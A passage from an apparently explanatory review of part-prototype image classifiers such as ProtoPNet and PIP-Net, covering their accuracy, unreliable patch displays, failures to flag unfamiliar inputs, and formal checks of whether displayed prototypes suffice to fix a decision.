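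Their patch labels need more scrutiny. In the classification tasks, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis label every patch of an abnormal training image as abnormal, including patches of healthy tissue. A new image counts as abnormal only if at least half of its 196 patches are classed as abnormal. An image with a small polyp can reach that threshold only if healthy tissue around the polyp is also classed as abnormal. They acknowledge that their labelling may bias the prototypes towards the surroundings of a lesion.

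### Accuracy against ordinary networks

In 2019, Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and that it was more accurate with two of the six encoders. A more recent comparison by Carretero and colleagues includes TesNet, which gives each class its own set of perpendicular directions, and LucidPPN, which processes colour and shape in separate networks. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

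| Design | Projects prototypes onto training patches | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (ordinary network) | – | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet | Yes | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoTree | Yes | 82.2 | 86.6 | 75.0 | 58.9 | 17.5 |
| TesNet | Yes | 84.6 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| ProtoPool | Yes | 85.5 | 88.9 | 80.8 | 71.7 | 92.7 |
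| PIP-Net | No | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| LucidPPN | No | 81.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 79.5 | 95.0 |
| OPAL | No | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

Several of these designs match or beat the ordinary network's accuracy on birds and cars, where researchers have tested them most. None of the eight earlier designs in the full comparison matched it on dogs or flowers, and the best of them on dogs was 4.5 points behind. A developer with a new kind of image should probably expect the earlier designs to lose some accuracy until tests show otherwise.

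OPAL beats the ordinary network on all five collections, but its developers ran the comparison and may not have trained the ordinary networks as well as possible. On birds, the larger versions of ConvNeXt scored 81.7% and 82.1%, while the smallest scored 84.2%, which suggests that more careful training would have raised the baseline. The rival designs may also have used different encoders. Schlinge and colleagues removed that difference by giving three designs the same ResNet-50 encoder. On birds, PIP-Net reached 74.0%, ProtoPNet 70.2% and ProtoPool 67.3%, so ProtoPool's lead over the other two disappeared. All three figures are well below the published ones, which Schlinge and colleagues expected because their training procedure differed from the original ones.

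A model can use projection and still be highly accurate. Saralajew and colleagues list accuracies of 85.8% on birds, 92.4% on cars and 93.3% on pets for ProtoViT, which uses projection. Their own design, which does not use it, scores slightly higher on all three.

### Which steps a person can follow

Given the distances in a part-prototype network, an auditor can repeat the remaining arithmetic by recomputing every similarity score, finding the highest for each prototype, multiplying these by the class weights and adding the results. The record of a decision therefore needs to include the encoder version, the position of each matching patch and all the class weights, as well as the entries needed for a simple classifier.

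A reviewer can repeat the sum, but it is long. Schlinge and colleagues counted the prototypes that scored more than a tenth as high as the best match. For an average bird photograph, there were 1,348 in ProtoPNet, 168 in ProtoPool and 68 in PIP-Net. A display that shows the top five leaves out nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues had suggested deleting prototypes that match background, but when Schlinge and colleagues did so, accuracy on birds fell by about one point, apparently because the deleted prototypes had been contributing to correct decisions.

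A less similar prototype can also add more to a class's score if its weight is larger. Saralajew and colleagues found that PIP-Net's average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay, so a blue jay prototype with a similarity of 0.5 adds 7.05 points, slightly more than the 6.96 from a green jay prototype with a similarity of 0.8. In one of their examples, PIP-Net classified a fish crow as a raven because a weaker match had a larger weight. An explanation that ranked the prototypes by similarity alone would have put the crow first.

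One remedy is to make the weights for each class add up to 1. Saralajew and colleagues tried this on PIP-Net, and accuracy on birds dropped to 28.6%. It recovered to 87.8% when they also let the absence of a part count as evidence, such as the lack of a cardinal's broad beak. That design made the weights easy to compare, but it relied on the negative reasoning that Chen and colleagues had tried to avoid.

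An auditor can rerun the encoder and get the same vectors, so the decision remains traceable, but she cannot say why two patches came out close together. They may share a shape, a colour or something no person would notice. The highlighted patch may not even contain what the encoder responded to. Errors are also harder to correct. As with learning vector quantization, only retraining can undo the effect of a wrongly labelled photograph, because the photograph helped to train the encoder.

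### Do embedding distances reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A network in service will eventually receive an image unlike any in its training data, so a maximum distance would be very useful if it worked on embeddings as it does in a simple classifier.

Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel made an early attempt to use distances inside a network in 2018 with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. Their method stores the embeddings of the training examples at every layer of an ordinary network. For a new input, it finds the nearest training examples at each layer and counts how many have a label different from the proposed one. It then compares that count with the counts for examples held back from training. If the neighbours' labels differ from the proposed one unusually often, the prediction receives a low credibility score. The score measures whether the neighbours' labels match the prediction, not how close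 the neighbours are to the input.

There is a mathematical reason to expect part-prototype networks to flag unfamiliar inputs too. ProtoPNet's similarity score approaches zero as the distance between a patch and a prototype grows. If every patch is far from every prototype, all the class scores are close to zero and softmax gives each of the 200 species a probability of about 0.5%. Saralajew and colleagues cite a proof of this behaviour for a closely related family of classifiers, and several experiments in which such networks detected unfamiliar inputs.

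The proof applies to inputs whose embeddings are far from the prototypes, but it does not show that the encoder will place an unfamiliar image there. Training moves the embeddings of different birds apart but does not control where the encoder places cars or X-rays, which may be anywhere. The headlight that matched a bird's eye scored 3.23 out of 4, so the embeddings of at least some car parts are close to those of bird parts.

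Some similarity formulas don't show when a patch is far from every prototype. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis divide the distance to each prototype by the sum of the distances to all of them, so a patch at distances 1, 2 and 3 from three prototypes gets the same similarities as one at distances 10, 20 and 30. Relative similarity had the same weakness for the applicant with ten missed payments.

The PIP-Net paper claims that the model can decline to classify an unfamiliar image. Its class weights are never negative, so an image without any relevant prototype should score close to zero for every class. However, the prototype scores for each patch must add up to 1 whatever the image shows. The class scores stay low only if an unfamiliar patch spreads that total thinly across many prototypes or activates prototypes that have little weight for any class.

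Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the reported results. They trained some PIP-Net models on pictures of skin lesions and others on X-rays of bones, then gave them photographs of birds. The models never abstained, and on average they accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar, even with thresholds more favourable than the one PIP-Net's developers had proposed.

This was a side finding in a paper about deliberate manipulation, and it covers one design and two medical tasks, so it does not refute every report of successful detection. It is still a serious failure, because a bird looks very different from a skin lesion. A scan from a new type of scanner, or of a disease missing from the training data, would differ much less from the training images and would probably be harder to catch. Before relying on a distance limit, a certifier should ask for tests on the unfamiliar inputs the system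 is likely to receive. The results should include both the share of those inputs the system accepts and the share of ordinary inputs it rejects.

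## Do the displayed prototypes show what the network compared?

The prototypes that a part-prototype network displays can mislead a reviewer in two independent ways. Suppose the network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow and shows a box around the bird's head next to a box around the head of a stored sparrow. The reviewer will assume that the pixels inside the boxes produced the similarity score, and that the two heads match in a way she can see. But a box may surround a branch even though the score came from the bird. Or the box may be in the right place, but the network may have matched the two patches on a property that no person would notice.

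### From similarity map to box

For each prototype, ProtoPNet computes a similarity map, the 7 × 7 grid of scores for the 49 patches. According to Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, the program then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph, interpolating smoothly between cells, and keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest values. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. ProtoTree sets every cell except the highest-scoring one to zero before enlarging the grid. Each program also uses its procedure to mark the prototype in the training photograph it came from, so the marked region can be wrong in either photograph of the displayed pair.

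Enlarging the grid makes sense only if each cell describes the matching part of the photograph. But each patch vector depends on a much wider area, called its receptive field. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels. A 3 × 3 filter in the second layer covers nine outputs of the first, so it depends on 5 × 5 pixels. Layers that skip positions widen the area faster. In the deep encoders that ProtoPNet uses, one patch vector may depend on the whole photograph. ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field but, as Xu-Darme and colleagues point out, never uses it.

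In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) built a tiny network in which the enlarged map marks the wrong corner. The input is a 3 × 3 image with a 1 in the top left and zeros elsewhere. Each of the two layers has a single 3 × 3 filter that copies the value diagonally up and to the left of its centre. The first layer moves the 1 to the middle of the image. The second does the same but computes an output only at every other position, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid with the 1 in the bottom right. Enlarging this grid highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top left pixel had any effect.

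Nobody would train such a network, but it proves that the architecture alone does not guarantee that the map highlights the right location. Wolf and colleagues also checked ProtoPNet's maps against proposed requirements for methods that assign credit to pixels. One is that a pixel with no influence should receive no credit, which the tiny network violates. Another is that a pixel with influence should receive some, but the 5% cut-off removes many that have it. A third is that the credits should add up to the quantity they explain, which they cannot do here because the map contains values from all 49 cells and the score comes from only one. These problems don't affect an auditor's recalculation of the class scores, which starts from the similarity scores and doesn't use the picture.

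### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If the box is in the right place, blackening the pixels inside it should sharply reduce the similarity score. Xu-Darme and colleagues used this test to compare the enlarged map with two other ways of finding the important pixels. SmoothGrads measures how strongly the score responds to small changes in each pixel, and averages the result over several noisy copies of the photograph. Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP) passes the highest similarity score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the pixels.

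They deleted up to 2% of the photograph's pixels, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured the fraction of the original score that remained at the same grid position. The table gives the average fraction for patches in test photographs, with a ResNet50 encoder. Lower figures are better, and the last column is a control with randomly ranked pixels.

| Network and photographs | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
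|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Deleting the pixels ProtoTree highlighted had little more effect than deleting pixels at random. ProtoPNet's map did much better on birds, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues had cropped the photos to the bird, leaving less background for its box to cover.

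The rows are harder to compare because the two networks convert distances into scores differently. ProtoTree's score is e^(−d²). If a deletion raises the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.3, ProtoPNet's score falls to 61% of its original value and ProtoTree's falls to 82%. Some of the gap between the rows may therefore come from the difference in formulas rather than from the accuracy of the maps.

Xu-Darme and colleagues then used the hand-drawn bird outlines supplied with the photographs to count the displayed patches that had less than 5% of their area on the bird. With ProtoTree's enlarged maps, 35.4% of prototypes and 51.9% of test patches fell below this threshold, compared with 0.5% of each with PRP. An engineer relying on the enlarged maps would conclude that about a third of the prototypes had learned background, when nearly all of them responded at least partly to birds. The 5% threshold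 is lenient, though, and a patch that passes it may still depend heavily on the branch.

The false alarms were less common with ProtoPNet, and some of the alarms were probably real. With an older encoder, VGG19, 23.3% of its test patches missed the bird according to the enlarged map, and 16.6% still did according to PRP. An imprecise display can also hide a real fault. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), a longer version of the paper by Xu-Darme and colleagues, cites earlier work in which ProtoPNet's display hid the fact that the network had learned to recognise a class by an irrelevant mark, such as a watermark, that appeared in many of that class's photographs.

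### Crediting every pixel

Wolf and colleagues propose replacing the enlarged map with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. In this case, the method divides the distance between a patch and a prototype among the image's pixels. To find one pixel's share, it replaces some of the pixels, including that one, with a neutral value, then restores that pixel and measures how much the distance changes. It averages this change over every possible choice of which other pixels are replaced. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the distance for the full image and the distance for an image with every pixel replaced.

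An exact calculation would take more evaluations than any computer could perform, because the number of sets doubles with each added pixel. Wolf and colleagues use an approximation that needs only a few evaluations. They also remove the logarithm from ProtoPNet, which makes the class scores weighted sums of the distances themselves and lets a reader add up the contributions.

They tested the result on each prototype's own training photograph, where the distance is zero, by removing pixels in order of importance and measuring how much the distance grew. A more negative score is better. On birds, ProtoPNet's maps scored −0.0004 and the Shapley values −3.72. On chest X-rays, the scores were −0.0014 and −8.82. The gaps partly reflect the choice of test, because Shapley values are averages of the effect of removing pixels. The Shapley ranking can also scatter its deletions across the image, which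 may disturb the encoder more than deleting a single connected area.

The new maps are harder to read, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. ProtoPNet displays a prototype as a small part, such as a wing bar. In the Shapley maps, the bird prototypes covered most of the body and head, along with large areas of background. On X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia, ProtoPNet placed almost all the pneumonia prototypes in the background, which would be no use to a doctor. The Shapley maps showed parts of the lung, but every prototype also included general anatomy such as the heart and spine.

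Another result from Xu-Darme and colleagues seems to conflict with this, but it cannot settle how much of the bird a prototype depends on. When they deleted pixels in the order PRP gave, the average ProtoPNet prototype with a ResNet50 encoder lost 80% of its score on its own photograph before 2% of the pixels were gone, which suggests that it depends on a small part. But ProtoPNet's logarithmic score is most sensitive near a perfect match, where a squared distance of only 0.2 lowers it by four fifths. A small deletion can therefore sharply lower the score even if the match depended on most of the bird.

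### Changing everything outside the box

A reviewer who sees a box will tend to assume that nothing outside it mattered. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test this assumption by altering the photograph only outside the box. They find the prototype with the highest score and draw a box around the top 10% of pixels, compared with ProtoPNet's usual 5%. A search program then makes 40 rounds of small adjustments to the pixels outside the box, each chosen to lower that prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, these adjustments would not change it.

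ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% on average, and about 13 more prototypes from other species overtook the one that had been strongest. Its accuracy on the altered photographs dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%.

Sacha and colleagues also propose a way to train the network to make the box more accurate. During training, the network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked. A penalty discourages any difference between the two similarity maps. They combine this with a simpler technique, covering random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. The table shows the best version they found of each design. The first accuracy figure is for ordinary photographs and the second is for altered ones.

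| Design | Fall in score, original | Accuracy, original | Fall in score, retrained | Accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4 → 68.2 | 1.7% | 76.5 → 74.0 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8 → 76.0 | 8.4% | 81.2 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5 → 70.4 | 1.7% | 82.9 → 78.0 |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6 → 75.8 | 0.1% | 82.6 → 81.5 |

ProtoPool improved least. The TesNet version in the table uses only the random rectangles, which also worked well by themselves in ProtoPNet. There they reduced the fall in score to 5.0% and gave better accuracy than the full method, at 78.6% on ordinary photographs and 77.0% on altered ones. An engineer might reasonably use only the rectangles, because the full method's second pass through the network lengthens training by about 40%.

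A small fall in one score can accompany a large loss of accuracy. When the background was altered, ProtoTree's strongest score fell by only 6.5%, but its accuracy fell by 12 points, presumably because the change also affected its other prototypes. A certifier should therefore ask for both the change in score and the change in accuracy.

The test searches for harmful changes, so an ordinary change of background may have a much smaller effect. But the search may miss the worst possible change, so a small measured drop does not prove that the area outside the box is irrelevant.

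PRP works on a finished network and leaves its decisions unchanged, so an auditor could use it to check the boxes in a system already in service. Retraining makes the simple box more trustworthy but produces a new network that needs its own assessment. Newer designs may use neither remedy. In OPAL, Carretero and colleagues still locate a part by rescaling the position of the strongest grid cell to the size of the photograph. They describe the resulting patch as the exact evidence for the score, but the score depends on the cell's whole receptive field.

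### Matches that a person would not make

Even if the box is in the right place and contains a bird's head, the reviewer still has to know what made the network rate it as similar. Distances between embeddings need not match the similarities people see, so Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that comparing embeddings is not enough to make a classifier interpretable.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated the gap in two experiments on ProtoPNet. They misled its comparisons with specially crafted noise in the first, and in the second with the traces left by JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail that people hardly notice. The second result is more worrying for ordinary use because it doesn't require an attack. If one hospital compresses its scans and another does not, two scans that look the same to a radiologist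 could match different prototypes.

The substitution experiment described earlier shows how wide the gap can be. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT bird classifiers with the closest patches from photographs of cars. They also tried substitutes from 13 other bird species. In a separate test, they used car photographs for projection during training, without searching for close matches. The table gives the percentage of bird photographs that each version classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

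| Encoder | Original bird prototypes | Substitutes from other bird species | Substitutes from cars | Cars used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 74.5 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 77.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 68.6 |

With the CaiT encoder, patches of cars worked as well as patches of other birds. DeiT-Tiny lost 4.8 points even with patches of other birds, so most of its loss with car patches would have occurred with other birds too. The figures in the last column are much lower, so these results depended heavily on finding car patches whose embeddings were already close to the original prototypes.

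A likely explanation is that the classifier uses its prototypes as landmarks. A navigator can work out a ship's position from its distances to a few lighthouses, whether or not the lighthouses resemble the ship. Similarly, the classifier can use 2,000 similarity scores to locate a photograph among the embeddings, whatever the prototypes depict, and refitted weights can map that location to a species. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the displayed matches are meaningful.

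Despite this experiment, matches between real bird patches may still be meaningful. A network with its original prototypes may well match one red head with another because both are red heads. But the reader cannot tell this from the display, because people readily find a reason for any match. Baniecki and Biecek looked at the patches closest to individual car prototypes and could see black wings paired with black car doors, and a dark head paired with a dim car window. They warn that such readings are only guesses about what the model has learned, and that people make the same kind of guesses when the prototypes are birds.

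Some matches paired blue birds with blue parts of cars and red birds with red parts, so colour alone may have been enough. In a network with bird prototypes, a reviewer would see two blue wings and might think the network had recognised their shape.

Baniecki and Biecek also found that an attacker who controls training can make a network change its decision when an image contains a hidden mark, while the displayed explanation conceals the mark's influence. PIP-Net was vulnerable to this attack, although prototype substitution cannot affect it because it does not store projected prototypes.

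### Making the match easier to interpret

One response to these results is to train the encoder so that its similarities agree better with human perception. PIP-Net takes this approach, using the pairs of altered photographs described earlier. For each patch, training multiplies the two versions' prototype scores term by term, sums the products, and uses the negative logarithm of the sum as a penalty. With two prototypes, if both versions score 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, the sum is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If the second version's scores are reversed, the sum is 0.18 and the penalty rises to 1.71. Another term keeps the network from assigning every patch to the same prototype.

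This teaches the network to ignore the particular alterations the developer chose. But the penalty contains no information about which different birds people consider alike, so two wings that look unrelated to a person can still share a prototype. That information has to come from another source, such as ProtoPDebug, a method cited by Baniecki and Biecek, which uses people's feedback to correct a prototype network.

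Another proposed reply, which Schlinge and colleagues describe, is to illustrate each learned prototype with several patches from the training set. If a single patch shows a red head, the prototype could stand for the colour, the shape or the feather texture. If the other patches show a red wing and a red tail, colour becomes the obvious candidate, although the reader is still guessing.

An engineer can test a guess about which property produced a match by changing one property at a time. The longer paper by Xu-Darme and colleagues describes a method that alters the colour, shape, texture, saturation or contrast of a photograph and records how the similarity to each prototype changes. If changing the hue removes most of the similarity and changing the shape hardly affects it, the match depended mainly on colour. Because the method alters the whole photograph, it works even if the highlighted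 box is in the wrong place. An operator could report the result beside the patches, for example as "mostly colour".

LucidPPN uses separate networks for colour and shape, so the reader can see the contribution of each and would notice if a blue wing matched a blue door on colour alone. But Carretero and colleagues point out that LucidPPN depends on a separate model to find the parts of the object. A certifier would have to examine that model too, since an error there could spoil the comparison. Shape is also still represented as an embedding, so two shapes that are close in the embedding may look different to a person.

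### Scoring prototypes automatically

User studies are expensive, and developers want to compare designs before they recruit anyone. Two suites of automatic measures appeared in 2025. Schlinge and colleagues assembled 22 measures for part-prototype networks, 13 of them new, in the open-source library QuanProto. They applied the measures to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, using PRP rather than enlarged maps to locate the prototypes.

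The photographs in this suite make some faults easier to detect. The bird collection includes outlines and the positions of body parts, so a program can check where a prototype responds. Another collection of animals is split so that the training and test photographs have different backgrounds. A network that had learned to recognise grass instead of cows should do worse on such a test. The counts of active prototypes given earlier also came from this suite.

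Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, introduced ProtoScore, a suite of scores intended for several kinds of data, especially measurements over time. It scores seven of the twelve properties in a published list of properties of good explanations, including whether the prototypes reflect the model's predictions and whether they stay the same when the developer retrains the model. It also scores two added properties, the quality of the embedding space and how well the prototypes represent the data. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the suite averages them.

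A certifier should ask for the separate scores, because a model can fail completely on one property and still have a high average. A model that scored 1 on eight of the nine properties and 0 on the ninth would average 0.89.

ProtoScore also uses distances between embeddings, including those between prototypes and clusters of training data. A reviewer can use these distances to find nearly identical prototypes or groups of examples with no prototype nearby, but not to detect that the encoder has placed a headlight next to a bird's eye, because the distances come from the encoder itself. Coherence, the agreement between an explanation and what its users already know, is the only one of the twelve published properties that covers this problem. Monke and colleagues leave it out of the score because they consider it impossible to assess automatically, and recommend user studies instead.

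## Are the displayed prototypes enough to fix the decision?

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier's explanation lists every case that votes on the label, so it omits nothing that could change the answer. In a part-prototype network, every prototype contributes to the class scores, but ProtoPNet displays only a fixed number of the best matches, in practice ten, and omits hundreds of others. Even if every displayed match is accurate and makes sense to a person, another image could have the same displayed matches and receive a different label.

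### Two penguins with the same explanation

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The network has five prototypes and calculates its class scores as ProtoPNet does.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in photograph 1 | Score in photograph 2 |
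|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For photograph 1, the class scores are:

emperor: 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47

royal: 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115

The network answers "royal penguin". In photograph 2, the two emperor prototypes match much better:

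emperor: 10 × 6 + 10 × 7 + 7 × 1 = 137

royal: 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115

The network now classifies the bird as an emperor penguin. If the display shows only the best match, the explanation for both photographs is "royal's beak, score 8". A reviewer who had seen only photograph 1 would reasonably conclude that such a beak makes the bird a royal penguin, and she would be wrong about photograph 2. The displayed score is accurate both times, so the explanation is faithful in what it shows, but it isn't sufficient to determine the decision.

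### Checking a list of matches

Researchers in formal explainable AI, a field that applies mathematical proof to explanations, use the term abductive explanation for a set of conditions that guarantees the decision. For images, they have usually stated the conditions in pixels, so that any image with the same values at those pixels gets the same label. Finding such a set takes many expensive calls to a theorem prover, and scattered pixels mean little to most people. Soria and colleagues state the conditions in terms of the embedding instead. Their abductive latent explanation is a set of comparisons with prototypes such that every input satisfying them gets the same class. ("Latent" refers to the embedding.)

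A program can check whether a list of the best-matching prototypes is enough to fix the decision. No unlisted prototype scored higher than the lowest score on the list, and ProtoPNet's scores cannot fall below 0, so every unlisted score lies between these limits. For each rival class, the program gives every unlisted prototype the score that most helps the rival against the predicted class. This is the lowest listed score if the prototype's weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class, and 0 otherwise. If the predicted class still beats every rival, no combination of unlisted scores can reverse the decision.

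For photograph 1, a list containing only the royal's beak allows every other score to be anything from 0 to 8. The emperor does best if the first three prototypes score 8 and the crests score 0:

emperor: 10 × 8 + 10 × 8 + 7 × 8 = 216

royal: 5 × 8 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 0 = 120

The list fails, so the program adds the next best match, the emperor's neck patch at 3. No remaining prototype can now score above 3:

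emperor: 10 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 81

royal: 5 × 3 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 0 = 95

The prediction is still royal penguin even in the worst case. The sufficient explanation is "royal's beak 8, emperor's neck patch 3, nothing else above 3". The second entry is evidence against the decision, but it is necessary because it limits how strong the remaining evidence for an emperor could be. A display of only the matches that support the predicted class would omit it.

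Strictly, this explanation covers only photographs whose two listed scores are exactly 8 and 3, and almost no other photograph will have those scores. A developer could use the 14-point margin to cover more photographs. The royal penguin still wins if the beak scores above 6.6 and nothing else scores above 3, and a reader can apply that rule to any other photograph whose scores she has.

The check can prove that a list is sufficient but not that it is insufficient. The beak alone failed the check with hypothetical scores of 8 for each kind of beak and 0 for the crests. A photograph of both birds together might come close to these scores, but perhaps no photograph produces them exactly.

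### Using the distances between prototypes

The limits in this check are crude because they ignore where the prototypes lie in the embedding space. If a patch is very close to one prototype, it cannot also be close to another that is far from the first. The triangle inequality makes this precise. For a patch z and prototypes p and q,

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

The distances between prototypes are fixed after training, so a program can compute them in advance. Suppose a patch is 0.3 from the prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head, and that prototype is 1.0 from the prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The patch must then be between 0.7 and 1.3 from the Brewer's sparrow prototype, so ProtoPNet's formula gives a similarity score between 0.46 and 1.11. The simpler check would allow any score from 0 to 2.49, the score of the listed match.

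These limits apply to only one patch. A prototype's score is its highest similarity to any of the 49 patches, and a patch the explanation leaves out could match any prototype perfectly. The program therefore generally has to list at least one comparison for every patch, and the explanation becomes a list of patch–prototype pairs.

Soria and colleagues also propose a method based on spheres. If the distance from the patch to a prototype is known, the patch lies on a sphere around that prototype. Two such spheres meet in a smaller sphere, which the program encloses in the smallest possible ball. If the patch is 0.6 from one prototype and 0.8 from another, and the two prototypes are 1.0 apart, the ball has a radius of 0.48 and its centre lies 0.36 of the way from the first prototype to the second. A third prototype 1.5 from that centre must be between 1.02 and 1.98 from the patch. Each further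 comparison shrinks the ball or leaves its size unchanged, whereas an extra comparison may add nothing under the triangle inequality.

The paper's formula for the centre of the ball is wrong in some cases, so an assessor who programs this method herself should be careful with it. The paper puts the centre √(r₁² − r₃²) from the first prototype, towards the second, where r₁ is the distance from the patch to the first prototype and r₃ is the radius of the ball. But if r₂ is the distance from the patch to the second prototype and d is the distance between the prototypes, the centre lies on the side of the first prototype away from the second when r₂² is greater than r₁² + d². The paper's formula then misplaces the ball, which can miss the patch. The expression (d² + r₁² − r₂²)/(2d) gives the right position in both cases, with a negative value meaning the side away from the second prototype.

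Both geometric methods add pairs until the check succeeds, then remove each pair in turn, putting it back if the check fails without it. The simpler method, which Soria and colleagues call top-k, adds prototypes in order of score and stops as soon as the list passes the check. None of the three methods needs a theorem prover.

### How many matches a decision needs

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class on each of seven image collections. The table gives the average number of best matches that the top-k method had to list.

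| Images | Prototypes | Accuracy | All decisions | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 98% | 9 | 9 | None sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 90% | 25 | 12 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 100 | 83% | 41 | 37 | 62 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 82% | 78 | 68 | 123 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2,000 | 84% | 239 | 217 | 352 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 72% | 288 | 194 | 526 |
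| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 1,000 | 62% | 897 | 868 | 941 |

On every collection except the digits, the average decision needed more than ten matches. These averages don't establish Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations were misleading for these networks. Correct decisions about cars needed 12 matches on average, so many of them may have needed ten or fewer. A failed check also shows only that some possible scores would fit the same explanation and give a different label, not that any image produces those scores. It therefore doesn't establish that such images exist, as Soria, Chihani and colleagues inferred in an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, after finding that ten matches were never enough for a less accurate bird classifier, which needed 427 on average. Still, nobody has shown that ten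 matches are enough for birds, and a certifier should not assume it.

The long lists for birds suggest that other species' prototypes often rank among the best matches. In a simplified network where every prototype had a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others, the ten best matches would always be sufficient if they were the predicted species' ten prototypes. None of a rival species' ten prototypes could score higher than the lowest match on the list, so the rival's total could at most equal the predicted species' total. ProtoPNet's training makes mixed lists likely, because its cluster term requires a photograph to be close to only one of its species' ten prototypes. The workshop paper gives a similar diagnosis, a "disorganized" embedding space in which prototypes of different classes are poorly separated.

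The length of an explanation also depends on the check used. On CIFAR-10 the encoder produces a single patch for the whole image, so a patch–prototype pair is equivalent to a prototype and the methods are directly comparable. For the same network, the triangle inequality needed 8.7 comparisons on average and top-k needed 41.4. Soria and colleagues present the length of the explanations as a finding about prototype networks rather than a limitation of their method, but on CIFAR-10 most of the length came from top-k's looser limits. Even with the tighter limits, the explanation is not easy to follow, because a reader would also need the distances between prototypes.

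On birds, the triangle inequality needed an average of 671 pairs per correct decision, or about 14 per patch. The sphere method did not finish within two days on the collections with larger photographs.

### Length as a warning sign

Wrong decisions needed longer lists than correct ones on every dataset with reported figures. The difference was large on cars, at 141 matches against 12, and small on CIFAR-100, at 941 against 868. With the triangle inequality, wrong decisions about birds needed all 98,000 possible pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length of an explanation could measure the network's uncertainty, so an operator might send decisions with unusually long explanations to a human reviewer.

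Part of the reason is that close decisions need longer lists. If the royal's beak in photograph 1 scored 5 instead of 8, the royal penguin would still win, by 85 to 47, but the two-entry list would no longer be enough to fix the decision, and the program would have to add the crests. The length of the list therefore partly repeats information in the gap between the class scores, which takes no extra work to compute.

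*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports a test of explanation size as a way to detect errors, though for pixel explanations of ordinary networks. On digits and traffic signs, with 500 correct and 500 wrong classifications from each, explanation size was competitive with the network's highest class probability. An operator who already logs that probability may therefore gain little from a length limit alone.

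For prototype networks, Soria and colleagues report only averages. An operator would need to know how many wrong and how many correct decisions a given length limit would flag, which depends on how much the list lengths of the two groups overlap. A length limit will also miss confident mistakes. If the encoder mistakes an emperor's beak for a royal's and finds no other strong match, the list will be short and the decision won't be flagged.

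### Other ways of measuring similarity

The geometric methods described so far require Euclidean (L2) distances, which many newer networks don't use. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien et al., 2026) extends the methods to four other designs. The top-k method needed no real change because it uses only the order of the scores and the lowest possible score.

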